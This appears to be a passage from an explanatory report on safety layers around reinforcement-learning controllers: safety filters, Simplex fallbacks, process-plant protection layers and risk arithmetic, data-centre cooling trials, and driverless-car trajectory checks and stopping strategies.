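Their remedy starts with two identical networks, so the gap between them is zero in every state. Training widens the gap in states the policy visits and narrows it in randomly chosen ones, so a large gap now means the state is familiar. They used the gap to switch between trained policies, which improved performance on the same simple task. A chemical plant has far more variables, and its unfamiliar states are harder to imitate with random numbers.

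Any such trigger can intervene needlessly or miss a case in which it should have acted. Suppose a policy acts once a minute, or 525,600 times a year, and the trigger wrongly flags 0.1% of familiar states. It would then intervene needlessly about 526 times a year, or ten times a week. If five dangerous unfamiliar events occur each year and the trigger catches 90% of them, fewer than one intervention in a hundred is justified, and the trigger still misses one event every two years. A less sensitive setting would reduce needless interventions but miss more events.

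The delivery robot had the same trade-off. Its decision module estimated the curve of the path from nearby waypoints. Using more waypoints smoothed out noise but could hide a sharp bend. Jäger and colleagues chose the larger number for the real robot to avoid needless interventions.

Unfamiliar states are also different from unsafe ones. A new grade of raw material may be harmless, while a policy with a badly designed reward can overheat a reactor in conditions it has met thousands of times. A trigger for unfamiliar inputs would miss the overheating even if it worked perfectly. The trigger also has to act while the fallback can still recover the system, so detecting an unfamiliar input when the tank is at 93% is too late.

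### Switching back and forth

In the traditional Simplex design, the fallback keeps control permanently once it has taken over (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019, *Neural Simplex Architecture*). This is simple, but the system then loses all the benefit of the learned controller after a single false alarm.

Switching back too readily causes a different problem. If the tank's fallback takes over at 87% and hands back control as soon as the level drops below 87%, the two controllers may alternate every few minutes and wear out the valve. The usual remedy is *hysteresis*, a separate, lower threshold for the return. If the learned controller gets control back only at 80%, the level needs at least three and a half minutes to reach 87% again. The delivery robot's module likewise returned control only once the robot was back in a region close to the path, and the exact threshold within that region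 made little difference.

Phan and colleagues also retrain the neural controller after it proposes an unsafe action, so that it needs fewer interventions. But the policy in use is then no longer the one engineers tested.

With a filter, rapid alternation (or "chattering") happens when a policy keeps pushing towards a limit and the filter keeps pushing it back. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues created this conflict by having a simulated drone fly a figure of eight slightly larger than its permitted space. Training the policy with the filter on, and penalising it for each correction, reduced their measure of how abruptly the commands changed from 16.4 to 3.8.

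### Policies that come to rely on the filter

Training with a filter can also teach a policy to depend on it. Suppose a filter never lets a valve open beyond 50%. Proposals of 60% and 100% then have the same effect and earn the same reward, so training doesn't steer the policy toward the milder one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls this *action aliasing*. Penalizing corrections makes the rewards differ again, because the proposal of 100% needs a larger correction.

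Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured how much the size of the penalty matters. The highest possible score in their simulation was 250.

| How the policy was trained | Score with the filter | Score without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200 | 222 |
| Filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 213 | 11 |
| Filter, penalty weight 1 | 214 | 31 |
| Filter, penalty weight 10 | 211 | 211 |

The three policies trained with the filter look almost the same when it is on, but two of them can barely fly the course without it. The policy with the largest penalty kept its score without the filter but still broke the safety limits, as all the others did.

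Oh and colleagues prove that training behind a filter need not reduce the performance a policy can eventually reach, provided the filter is perfect and the same filter stays on after training. A perfect filter blocks every action leading out of the largest possible recoverable set and allows all others. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) also uses one filter in both training and deployment, so that policies learn to avoid needless overrides. According to *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026), the filter should stay on because the guarantee applies to the filtered actions, not to the policy alone.

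A filter failure can therefore leave the system without protection and with a policy that performs poorly on its own. Switching to the fallback at once is safer than letting the policy continue alone. Engineers can check beforehand whether the policy depends on the filter by counting how often the filter changes an action and by running the policy without it in a simulator.

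## How does a plant take control away from a learned controller?

A process plant protects against a learned controller's failures with layers that act one after another as a disturbance gets worse. The innermost layer only trims a valve command, while the outermost vents the equipment to keep it from bursting. The inner layers act early and disrupt production little, but they share much of their equipment with the controller, so one fault can both cause the controller to err and disable those layers.

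### From output limits to relief valves

Suppose a policy sets the steam valve on a heated vessel once a minute. The vessel normally runs at 6 bar and can safely withstand 10. Its layers might look like this:

| Layer | Trigger | Response | What it shares with the learned controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output limits | The policy asks for more than 70% opening, or a change of more than 5 points | The DCS sends the nearest permitted value | DCS, valve |
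| Heartbeat | No fresh message for two minutes | The DCS switches to the fallback | Network, DCS, valve |
| PID or manual control | The heartbeat stops, or an operator switches the policy off | A PID loop or the operator sets the valve | DCS, valve, usually the sensor |
| Alarm | 7 bar | An operator cuts the steam | DCS screens, sometimes the sensor |
| Interlock | 8 bar | Fixed logic closes the steam valve | Often the DCS, sensor and valve |
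| SIS | 9 bar | Separate logic closes a separate valve | Ideally only the process itself |
| Relief valve | 10 bar | A spring-loaded valve vents the vessel | Only the process itself |

The output limits belong in the DCS, because a fault in the policy's program could remove any limits set inside it. The DCS limits don't use the pressure reading, so a bad sensor can't defeat them, but for the same reason they don't account for times when an opening of 70% is too much.

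The heartbeat is the message counter described earlier, which stops when the link or the policy's computer fails. The counter should come from the same calculation that chooses the valve position, because a separate background program can keep counting after the policy has stalled. Each message also needs a timestamp so that the DCS can reject a command based on old readings. With a two-minute timeout, the valve may stay at the policy's last setting for two minutes. Engineers must add that time to the fallback's recovery time when they calculate how early to switch.

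A PID loop that takes over should start from the valve's current position, and its target may also need to start from the current pressure. If the policy was holding 6.4 bar and the PID loop's usual target is 6 bar, the DCS can set the target to 6.4 and lower it gradually. Switching to PID protects against a bad policy but not against a frozen sensor, because the PID loop would act on the same wrong reading. An operator in manual control can at least compare that reading with other instruments.

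How much an alarm helps depends on how quickly the trouble develops. If the pressure rises by 0.1 bar a minute, the operator has ten minutes between the alarm and the interlock, but at 0.5 bar a minute, the operator has only two. Under guidance from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2003), engineers can count an alarm as protection only if they have documented the correct response, trained the operator and confirmed that there is enough time to respond. The alarm also can't use a sensor that belongs to the SIS, or a control-loop sensor whose failure could cause the emergency.

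Interlocks can also block a dangerous command. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, lists this as a function of plant control systems, whether the command is automatic or manual. For example, an interlock could keep the steam valve shut whenever the vessel is empty. Many interlocks run inside the DCS, so a DCS failure can disable them along with the alarm and the PID loop.

The SIS avoids this problem by having its own sensors, logic and valves. IEC gives the example of a steam valve shared by the SIS and the controller. If the valve jams open, the fault both raises the pressure and prevents the shutdown. The trip point must lie outside the normal operating range but far enough below the danger point to allow for measurement error and the time the system takes to respond. The tank in the previous section had to switch at 87% for the same reason.

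A relief valve needs no electricity, software or measurement, because pressure pushes it open. It may still be too small for a runaway reaction, and material from the process can block it. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) describes such a blockage at a BP Amoco plastics plant in Augusta, Georgia, in 2001 in a digest of its investigations. Hot waste plastic in a tank decomposed and foamed into the connecting pipes, where it hardened and plugged the vent line. Gas from the decomposing plastic could not escape, and when workers tried to open the tank's cover, it blew off and killed three of them.

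### Google's cooling controller and its successor

Google's 2018 data-centre cooling system is an example of the inner layers. It grew out of a 2016 program that only gave operators advice (Gamble and Gao, 2018, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*). The operators found the advice useful but laborious to carry out, and asked whether the software could make the changes itself.

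Every five minutes, a program in the cloud read thousands of sensors in the data centre. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperatures. The program discarded actions whose predicted effects were uncertain and, from those that met the operators' safety constraints, chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use. The data centre's local control system then checked the instructions against its own constraints before carrying them out.

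Other safeguards could remove the AI from control. Google monitored the AI's compliance with the constraints and kept the cloud and the site in constant communication. If the AI violated a constraint, the system switched automatically to a neutral state, with a smooth transfer to avoid sudden changes. Conventional rules were available as a backup, and operators could turn off AI control at any time.

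The second check protects against a fault in the cloud program or a corrupted message. Gamble and Gao mention no separate sensors for it, so a false temperature reading might have passed both checks. They also don't report how often the system rejected an action or switched to the backup. Google kept the AI within a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed, giving up some savings for safety. Even so, cooling was 12% more efficient than past performance at launch and about 30% more efficient after nine months.

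Sources disagree on whether the data-centre controller used reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) doesn't count it as confirmed, because a controller that predicts the results of actions and picks the best could equally be a form of predictive control. But Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, describe the core algorithm of a later system as similar to the data-centre controller's. The layers around the controller would work the same way either way.

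That later system came from DeepMind, Google and Trane, which supplies building controls. In three-month trials, it ran the chillers at a university campus and at a complex with shops, flats and a clinic. It used 9% less energy than Trane's conventional rules at one site and 13% less at the other, while meeting its constraints about as often. The survey describes these as two field experiments, not as evidence of broad, lasting use.

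Luo and colleagues explain the constraints in more detail than Google did in 2018. There were 59 limits on the actions themselves, such as the range of a temperature target, and the program could guarantee these by never proposing a forbidden action. Another 24 limits applied to future sensor readings, which the program could only predict. It trained several networks and, for an upper limit, rejected an action unless

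predicted reading + α × (disagreement between the networks) ≤ limit

The setting α determined how cautious the program was when the networks disagreed. The building's own control system then ran further safety checks and could change the action before it reached the equipment.

Limits on future readings depend on accurate predictions. Some settings had rarely changed under the old rules, so networks trained on past data often predicted from the building's state alone, regardless of the proposed action. Such a network predicts the same reading for a safe action and an unsafe one, which makes the filter useless. The team checked for this fault by changing one setting at a time and seeing whether the prediction moved as engineers expected.

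The fixed limits also caused problems. Some combinations of limits left no permitted action, so the team had to work out with the building's managers which limits were necessary. Thermometer readings also drifted, then jumped when someone recalibrated the thermometers, which changed the actual temperature at which any limit on those readings applied.

To compare the two controllers fairly, the team switched between them every day and ignored data from the first two hours after each switch, when the previous controller might still have been affecting the plant. This also gave the fallback regular use. If a plant almost never leaves AI control, its operators may not discover a fault in the fallback until they need it.

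### Japan's guideline for plants

*Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, 2021) set out where machine learning can fit among a plant's layers and distinguish two kinds of protection. An "external safety mechanism" checks the AI's output and corrects or blocks it, as the limits on the steam valve do. An independent safety system, such as an emergency shutdown, protects the equipment whatever the AI receives or produces.

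This distinction affects how strict the owner's requirements for the AI must be. International standards rate a safety function by its safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. A SIL 1 function may fail up to one time in ten when the plant needs it, and each higher level is ten times stricter. Under the Japanese guideline, a machine-learning component can carry at most SIL 1. If the analysis shows that a higher level is needed, the owner has to redesign the system, for example by adding an independent shutdown. Below SIL 1, the guideline uses its own finer scale, and an external safety mechanism lowers the AI's required level by one step on that scale.

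The guideline does not allow this reduction for several networks that check one another. It treats them as a single component, on the grounds that redundancy between machine-learning components is currently too hard to establish. That seems sensible for networks trained on the same data, which can all make the same mistakes. Under this rule, the disagreement test in the Trane trials would be part of the controller, not a separate layer.

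Owners must also test a reinforcement-learning system before putting it into service, even if the developer expects it to improve with use. They should decide in advance how to test later updates. The cooling agent in the Trane trials retrained every day on the latest data, so a plant using the same approach would need a test it could repeat daily. The guideline also advises limiting the AI's output range because optimizing its target to the limit can make the process unstable.

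The Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes published seven worked examples with the guideline, two of which concern software that chooses operating settings. One is the ENEOS and Preferred Networks system described earlier, which sends its output straight to the plant. Its developers had to keep that output within a safe range and set a maximum for how often the system fails to flag unfamiliar conditions ("this is an unknown field"). The council's documents list interlocks and safety valves as the protection outside the AI. They don't specify whether the flag switches the AI off or only informs the operator, which is much weaker protection if nobody is watching.

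The other example is the Yokkaichi system at the stage when operators still approved each setting. Its developers tested the policy on a year of past data from the real equipment, but the example has no flag for unfamiliar conditions. An operator who knows the column can partly make up for the missing flag. The system later moved to direct control, without the operator's approval, so the plant's other safeguards now matter more.

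The guideline covers only wrong decisions by the AI, not failures of the computers that run it. Even an AI that meets the guideline can add to the plant's risk if it often drives the process towards a shutdown, and engineers need a different calculation for that risk.

### How much credit does each layer earn?

IEC 61511 is the international standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industries. Engineers who apply it often use layer-of-protection analysis, in which they estimate how many times a year a dangerous situation would arise (the demand rate) and multiply that by each layer's probability of failure on demand.

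For the heated vessel, a demand is an occasion on which the pressure would burst the vessel if nothing intervened. Suppose this happens once in ten years. The alarm response fails one time in ten, the SIS one time in 100, and the relief valve one time in 100:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001 accidents a year

That is one in a million. The result changes quickly if the learned controller causes more demands or the layers share a sensor:

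| Situation | Demands a year | Alarm fails | SIS fails | Relief valve fails | Accidents a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| The controller causes one demand a year | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 in 100,000 |
| The alarm also uses the failed sensor | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 |
| The SIS uses it too | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 in 100 |

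In the second row, every layer works as well as before, but the plant relies on them ten times as often, so the risk rises tenfold. In the third row, the failed sensor that gave the controller a false reading also stops the alarm from sounding, and the risk is a hundred times the original. This row assumes the sensor causes every demand. If it causes half of them, the alarm fails 55% of the time on average, and the risk is about 1 in 18,000.

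The standard limits how much risk reduction engineers can claim. Ed Marszal, a member of the US committee that works on it, explains the current rules in a 2025 podcast from his consultancy, Kenexis. A protective function in the ordinary control system can reduce the calculated risk by a factor of ten at most. Engineers may count only one such function if the control system itself caused the demand, or two if something else did, such as a failed pump.

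This matters for learned controllers because most of the inner layers run in the DCS. If a learned controller acting through the DCS causes the demand, engineers can't claim a separate factor of ten for each of the output limits, the return to PID control, a DCS interlock and an alarm on the DCS screens. In the heated vessel, the alarm has already used the one allowance. The other inner layers still help by making demands rarer, but IEC doesn't let engineers assume that an ordinary control system has dangerous failures less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about once in 11 years. The starting point of one demand in ten years is therefore already close to the best they can claim, however good the policy or its safety filter.

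A spare control computer doesn't get around the rule. Marszal points out that a distributed control system normally keeps its backup on standby and switches to it only when it detects a fault in the main computer, so the backup never takes over if the fault goes undetected. The two computers also share some hardware and software.

The multiplication is unsuitable when demands occur more than about once a year. It assumes that demands are rare and that technicians usually find hidden faults in the SIS during routine tests. When demands are frequent, an emergency may occur before the next test can find a fault. Engineers then judge the SIS by how often it fails dangerously. A learned controller that causes a demand every few months would therefore change the kind of protection the plant needs.

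Even layers with no shared parts can fail for the same reason. Marszal gives the example of material that plugs both a relief valve and the sensors of the SIS. If this happens on one demand in 1,000, the probability that both layers fail is about 0.0011, which is 11 times the 0.0001 found by multiplying their separate failure probabilities. IEC gives a similar warning about installing two identical shutdown systems that each fail about 0.03% of the time. Multiplying those rates gives a ten-million-fold reduction in risk, but both systems could contain the same design error or freeze on the same night. A simpler second system built from different parts usually adds more protection.

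The alarm's figure of 0.1 also leaves less room for human error than it seems. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)* calculates that the equipment alone, from sensor to valve, can fail 4.5% of the time in an ordinary control system. To stay within 0.1, the operator then has to respond correctly about 94% of the time when the equipment works. Two minutes may be too short for that, especially if other alarms are sounding.

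### Why shutting down can be dangerous

The calculation includes no danger after a successful shutdown, but the plant still has to restart. Marszal's example is a fired heater, in which burning gas heats liquid flowing through tubes. If the flow stops, the tubes can overheat and burst, so the SIS cuts off the gas. Before operators can relight the flame, they have to purge the heater of any gas that might explode. The delay can spoil the product or force operators to restart a reactor or a distillation column as well.

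Some plants therefore use a milder response first. When flow through the tubes drops, the DCS turns the burner down to a small flame, known as minimum fire, and the SIS waits before it trips. The tubes can usually survive at minimum fire for many minutes, which may be long enough to start a spare pump. The delay is safe only if it is shorter than the time the tubes can last. The switch to minimum fire also shouldn't depend on the flow sensor that the control loop uses, because a falsely high reading from that sensor could make the loop reduce the flow and also hide the drop.

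Restarts are dangerous partly because operators have to establish stable flows, levels, temperatures and pressures while running many automatic systems by hand, according to CSB guidance on restarting after a hurricane. The best-known estimate, which the CSB takes from a 1995 industry book, is that accidents and near misses occur five times as often during start-up as in normal operation. It is based on losses up to 1992, so it is a weak guide to the rate today. A 2010 study of refineries found that half of such incidents happened during start-ups, shutdowns and other infrequent events, which occupy little of a plant's life. Neither figure separates planned restarts from those that follow an emergency trip.

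The tank at Augusta had received an unusually large amount of plastic during a failed start-up 12 hours before the accident. CSB (2005) reported that three of the 38 major incidents it had investigated since 1998 occurred during start-ups of continuous equipment. Those three killed 22 people and injured more than 170.

Two people died in 2008 when a Bayer CropScience unit in Institute, West Virginia, restarted after a long outage to upgrade its control system. The company had not properly tested and calibrated the equipment or trained the operators well enough on the new distributed control system. Installing a learned controller also changes the control system and what operators must know about it, though none was involved in this accident. *Understanding and managing the risk during transient operations* (2020), a review of similar incidents, found that people often made quick decisions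 after unexpected events without understanding the hazards.

Equipment can also become dangerous after it has stopped. At First Chemical in Pascagoula, Mississippi, in 2002, a distillation column exploded five weeks after its shutdown, injuring three workers. About 1,200 gallons of a reactive chemical had been left inside, and steam leaking through closed valves slowly heated it until it decomposed. Temperature alarms that stayed on after the shutdown might have prevented the explosion, which a switched-off controller could not have done.

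Reinforcement learning might eventually help operators through changes of this kind. The Japanese guideline describes a reinforcement learning program from the engineering company Chiyoda that advises refinery staff when they switch from one crude oil to another. They switch about every three days, adjusting more than ten settings over half a day. The program trains in a simulator and leaves the decisions to the operator. A policy trained only on steady production should stay off until the plant has settled.

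The risk calculation therefore has to include needless shutdowns. Suppose each restart of the heated vessel has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a serious accident. One false trip a year would then add ten times the original risk of one in a million. IEC advises engineers to specify how the plant restarts and, where it matters, how often false trips may occur. The trigger for unfamiliar inputs in the previous section intervened needlessly about ten times a week. Plant staff could tolerate that if each intervention only returned the valve to PID control, but they couldn't run a plant that shut down that often.

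## How does a driverless vehicle overrule its own plan or stop safely?

A driverless vehicle's software can reject a planned path before the car follows it. It can also carry out a prepared manoeuvre that ends in a stop if the car can no longer continue its trip safely. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) distinguish nominal safety from functional safety. Nominal safety fails when a car in full working order crashes because it made a bad decision. Functional safety concerns equipment faults, such as a dead computer. Path checks mainly address bad decisions, while the prepared stop is mainly for faults and conditions the car wasn't designed for.

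### Checking a planned trajectory

The simplest test of a trajectory is whether the car can physically follow it. Taking a bend with a 30-metre radius at 15 m/s (54 km/h) requires a sideways acceleration of speed² ÷ radius, or 7.5 m/s². Good tyres on a dry road can just about provide that. If a wet road allows only 4 m/s², the car will slide wide at any speed above about 11 m/s, so the checker should reject the plan.

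A collision check compares the space the car will occupy at each moment with the space that other road users may occupy. At 20 m/s, the car travels 2 metres in a tenth of a second, so a checker that tests positions at that interval must also test the whole strip of road between them. Predicting where other road users might be is harder. If the software predicts that a cyclist will ride perfectly straight, it will approve plans that pass too close, but if it allows for every swerve the cyclist could physically make, the car may never overtake.

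Some traffic laws are easy to turn into tests. For example, a plan fails if it crosses the stop line while the light is red. *Aurora's Verifiable AI Approach to Self-Driving* (Urmson, 2024) describes how the driverless-truck company Aurora codes such rules as *invariants*, requirements that must always hold, and lets its system learn the rest from expert drivers. Urmson points out that the traffic code doesn't specify how quickly a driver should slow down after another car cuts in. Even clear rules have exceptions. For example, a police officer can wave traffic through a red light, and a checker without that exception would reject the correct plan.

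NVIDIA's *An Introduction to the Safety Force Field* describes a layer that can monitor any driving software and prevent unacceptable actions, based on one principle for avoiding obstacles. The layer keeps collision avoidance separate from traffic rules, so an engineer can revise a rule without changing the collision check.

When a plan is rejected, the car also needs another within a fraction of a second. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a research system that looks for a recovery trajectory, checks it, and monitors for new hazards while the car follows it. If no candidate passes, the car brakes. The braking does not have to pass the check, so its safety is less assured than that of an approved trajectory.

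Braking is usually a sensible last resort, but it can hurt people. In March 2025, Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, recalled its software because the software could wrongly predict a collision and brake too hard. NHTSA linked Zoox vehicles to four collisions, three of which caused injuries. All four involved vulnerable road users, a category that includes cyclists and motorcyclists. The agency's account is unclear about whether a checker or the main planner triggered the braking.

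### A formula for following distance

Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance and self-driving systems, tries to avoid predicting other drivers at all. Mobileye calls the prediction of human behaviour unwieldy and has its checker assume the worst case instead, within stated bounds. The method, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), turns five common-sense rules into mathematics. They include not cutting in recklessly and taking care where visibility is limited. The rule against hitting someone from behind gives the simplest formula:

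minimum gap = *v*ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v* + ρ*a*)² ÷ 2*b* − *w*² ÷ 2*c*

The rear car's speed is *v* and the lead car's is *w*. The rear car takes a response time ρ to react and, in the worst case, accelerates at *a* during that time. It then brakes at *b* or harder, while the lead car brakes at no more than *c*. If the calculated gap is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The response time is 0.5 seconds, the rear car may accelerate at up to 2 m/s², it will brake at 4 m/s² or more, and the lead car will brake at up to 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10 metres at its original speed and another 0.25 metres by accelerating. It is then travelling at 21 m/s and needs 21² ÷ 8 = 55.1 metres to stop. The lead car stops in 20² ÷ 16 = 25 metres:

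10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 metres

At 20 m/s that is a gap of two seconds, close to what driving instructors teach. It depends heavily on the two braking rates, as the following results for the same speeds and response time show:

| Rear car brakes at least | Lead car brakes at most | Minimum gap |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 40.4 m |
| 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 22.0 m |
| 4 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 32.0 m |
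| 4 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 45.4 m |
| 4 m/s² | No limit | 65.4 m |
| 2 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 70.5 m |

Raising the rear car's guaranteed braking from 4 to 6 m/s² nearly halves the gap. In the last row, a slippery road halves both cars' braking, and the gap grows by 30 metres even though the cars are still evenly matched. If the lead car's braking has no limit, the rear car must treat the lead car as a stationary object. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject that setting because it would stop traffic from flowing normally.

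When the gap becomes too small, the rear car must make a *proper response*. It may keep accelerating within the limit until the response time is over, and must then brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The proof that it never hits the lead car works like the Simplex proof for the water tank, with the minimum gap as the edge of the recoverable set and braking as the fallback.

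A car with ten others around it can keep the calculation quick by working out its response to each one separately, then applying the strictest limit on its acceleration. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives formal proofs for cars travelling in the same direction and for cars meeting head-on in one lane, where both have to brake.

The guarantee holds only if the assumed limits are right. If the lead car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops in 20 metres, and a gap of 40.4 metres is 5 metres too short. A rear car that does the worst the rule permits then hits it at about 6.3 m/s (23 km/h). The rear car cannot measure how hard the car ahead is able to brake, and assuming stronger brakes requires a larger gap, into which other drivers will merge. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set the limits. That would also suit their employer, Mobileye, which could point to an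 official standard after a crash, but somebody has to decide how much risk is reasonable. Mobileye gives the example of a street lined with parked cars, where a car could avoid every child who might dash out only by driving far more slowly than anyone does.

RSS is also meant only to ensure that the car never *causes* a crash, since a car in the middle lane of a full motorway can't stop its neighbours from driving into it. And the formula can't calculate a gap to a vehicle that the sensors miss, such as a stopped lorry.

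### How independent is Waymo's validation layer?

Waymo's cars have a layer that can reject proposed trajectories. The company described this layer as separate in a 2025 post, and went further in a 2026 post by calling it independent. According to Waymo, the layer checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a "hard backstop" if the plan breaks a limit or risks a collision. In the same passage, Waymo says the layer is AI-based and uses techniques such as reinforcement learning.

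Those descriptions can all be true. A network could estimate how far a cyclist might swerve, and a fixed rule could then require the vehicle to stay at least a metre from that area. The vehicle would then be keeping a fixed distance from a learned estimate, which could be wrong. Waymo doesn't explain which parts of the layer are learned or what the reinforcement learning trains them to do, so outsiders can't tell how much the backstop relies on fixed limits.

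"Independent" could mean that a different team wrote the checker's code, that the checker was trained on different data, that it runs on another computer, or that it has its own sensors. Each kind of independence protects against different mistakes. The information Waymo's checker uses may not be independent, because at least part of it seems to come from the model whose plans it judges. According to Waymo's 2025 post, the driving model's World Decoder generates the car's trajectories and also produces "signals for trajectory validation". The same model also produces the readable outputs that other software can check, such as the objects around the car.

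Suppose the model misses a pedestrian in dark clothing, and the planner proposes a path through the spot where the pedestrian is standing. A checker that uses the same list of objects will approve the plan, however strict its rules are, because the pedestrian isn't on the list.

A checker becomes much less reliable if it shares even some of the planner's perception errors. Suppose it misses 1% of dangerous plans when its information is correct. If a fifth of all dangerous plans result from an object that neither the planner nor the checker has registered, the checker misses all of those and 1% of the rest, or 20.8% in total. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and other machines that use AI, warns that a shared fault in sensing, modelling or timing can cause both the check and the fallback to fail.

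Reinforcement learning could also cause the checker and the Driver to share errors. If both learned in the same simulator, both could underestimate how hard other cars brake. Under Japan's guideline for plants, such a pair would not count as redundant. Waymo could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing how often the checker rejects a plan and how often it approves one that leads to a near miss, but it has published neither figure.

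Older Waymo cars had a more clearly separate safety override. A safety report by Waymo (2020) describes independent collision-avoidance systems that scanned the road immediately ahead and behind, and slowed or stopped the car if the primary system failed to detect or respond to an object. The two later posts don't mention these systems.

Zoox makes a similar claim for its current robotaxi in *The Zoox Safety Case Framework* (2026), a company statement republished by CleanTechnica. The statement describes a collision checker that uses its own perception and algorithms to decide whether a trajectory is safe to execute. This checker could detect the pedestrian in dark clothing, unless both perception systems rely on the same blinded camera. Zoox does not say whether the checker is learned.

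Mobileye contrasts most clearly with Waymo because it appears to put fixed rules around a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Mobileye's *Prof. Amnon Shashua at CES 2026* (2026) describes a driving policy that learns by self-play among simulated cars, buses and pedestrians on real road layouts. Techtime's *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems* identifies the method as multi-agent reinforcement learning. Formal safety layers govern safety-critical control, and Mobileye does not use generative models there. Slides published by NIST, the US standards institute, show the same general arrangement, in which an AI-based planner proposes an action and an RSS checker substitutes the proper response if the action is unsafe.

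An engineer can recalculate the 40.4 metres by hand and test the code against it, which nobody can do with a neural network's judgement of a safe gap. Retraining the policy also can't change the rules. But the rules depend on perception just as much as Waymo's layer does. To address this, Mobileye runs one perception system on cameras alone and another on radar and lidar. It multiplies their chances of missing an object to estimate the chance that both miss it. As with a plant's safety layers, this estimate is too low if a single cause, such as heavy spray, can make both systems fail.

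A learned checker has an advantage in scenes that no rule covers, such as Waymo's example of a vehicle on fire near a clear lane. The safest design probably combines fixed minimum safety rules that no learned component can relax with a learned check that can only make the car more cautious. Waymo's layer may work this way, but the company's description also fits a much looser design.

### Choosing where to stop

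SAE International, an engineering society, defines the levels of driving automation in its standard J3016. In that standard, *fallback* means the response when the driving system fails or the vehicle leaves its operational design domain. At Level 3, a person in the vehicle must be ready to take over. At Level 4, which includes today's robotaxis, the system must reach a minimal risk condition without relying on anyone.

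J3016 lets the vehicle stop in its current path or leave the traffic lane first. Waymo bases its choice on the type of road, the traffic and the extent of the failure. J3016 uses a separate term, *failure mitigation strategy*, for a controlled stop in the current path after a failure so severe that the driving system can no longer perform a fallback.

A damaged car travelling at 100 km/h can brake hard at 8 m/s² and stop in 3.5 seconds and 48 metres. If it slows at a gentle 2 m/s² while searching for a gap in traffic and a hard shoulder, it takes 14 seconds and 193 metres to stop. The gentle stop gives the drivers behind much more time to react, but the car has to sense its surroundings, steer and brake for four times as long. The car can also continue slowly to a better stopping place, which can take minutes.

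After a **sensor fault**, the car can often continue because its sensors overlap, but it can't see as far and has to slow down. With a response time of half a second and braking of 4 m/s², a car that can see 60 metres ahead can stop within that distance from 20 m/s (72 km/h). If it can see only 30 metres, the limit is about 13.6 m/s (49 km/h). That may be fine on a city street, but on a motorway the car should pull over, since driving that slowly there is also hazardous. If it has lost its view to the right, pulling over to the right means moving into a space it can't see, so stopping in its lane may be better.

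A computer failure leaves less time to respond. At 20 m/s the car travels 2 metres every tenth of a second, so the backup must already be running, with current data about the road. If the backup is working properly, it can pull the car over. If it has also lost most of its sensor data, it may only be able to brake along the last approved path.

**A tyre failure** has no electronic backup. With a slow puncture, a pressure sensor can give enough warning for the car to slow down and leave at the next exit. A blowout pulls the car to one side and reduces its grip, so the controller has to steer against the pull and avoid braking hard while the car is unstable. It should then use the shoulder if the car can still reach it. The path checker also has to account for the fault, because its assumptions no longer hold. If the fault cuts the car's guaranteed braking from 4 to 3 m/s², the minimum gap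 in the earlier example rises from 40.4 to 58.8 metres, so following distances between those two values are no longer safe.

**Leaving the operational design domain** is partly preventable because the software can refuse routes outside the mapped area, but weather can still change during a trip. Waymo's 2020 report says that in a sudden snowstorm, for example, the car should come to a safe stop until conditions improve. All its equipment may still be working, so it usually has time to choose a good place to stop. Recognising that conditions are outside the domain can be harder than responding to them. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers Waymo cars that might slow but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads.

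The car may request advice from remote staff in any of these cases, but Waymo (2025) says the car does not rely solely on their input and stays in control throughout.

### Backup computers, brakes and steering

A car needs its steering, brakes and at least some of its sensing and computing to keep working after a fault, perhaps at reduced strength, until it has stopped. Engineers call such equipment *fail-operational*. *Fail-safe* equipment goes to a safe state after a fault. For example, a spring can close a plant's shutdown valve when the valve loses power. A moving car's steering can't use that approach, because wheels locked straight ahead are not safe on a bend.

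The 2020 Waymo vehicles had two independent power sources for the critical driving systems. The steering had two motors with separate controllers and power supplies, and a full secondary braking system could stop the car if the primary one failed. Duplicate communication lines carried the control commands, so the car could still pull over after a connector broke. Two inertial units, which track the car's motion, checked each other. When two units disagree, the software needs another measurement, such as wheel speeds, to tell which one is wrong.

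In 2020 Waymo described its backup as a secondary computer that ran in the background and would bring the car to a safe stop if the primary failed. Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (2026) compares the current design to two independent engines that work as one unit until a fault in one makes the other take over. The company doesn't specify whether a car on one computer finishes its trip or pulls over, or how much of the normal software one computer can run. If the two usually share the work, one alone may have to drop some of it. And if both run the same programs, a programming error can stop both at once, unlike a burnt-out chip.

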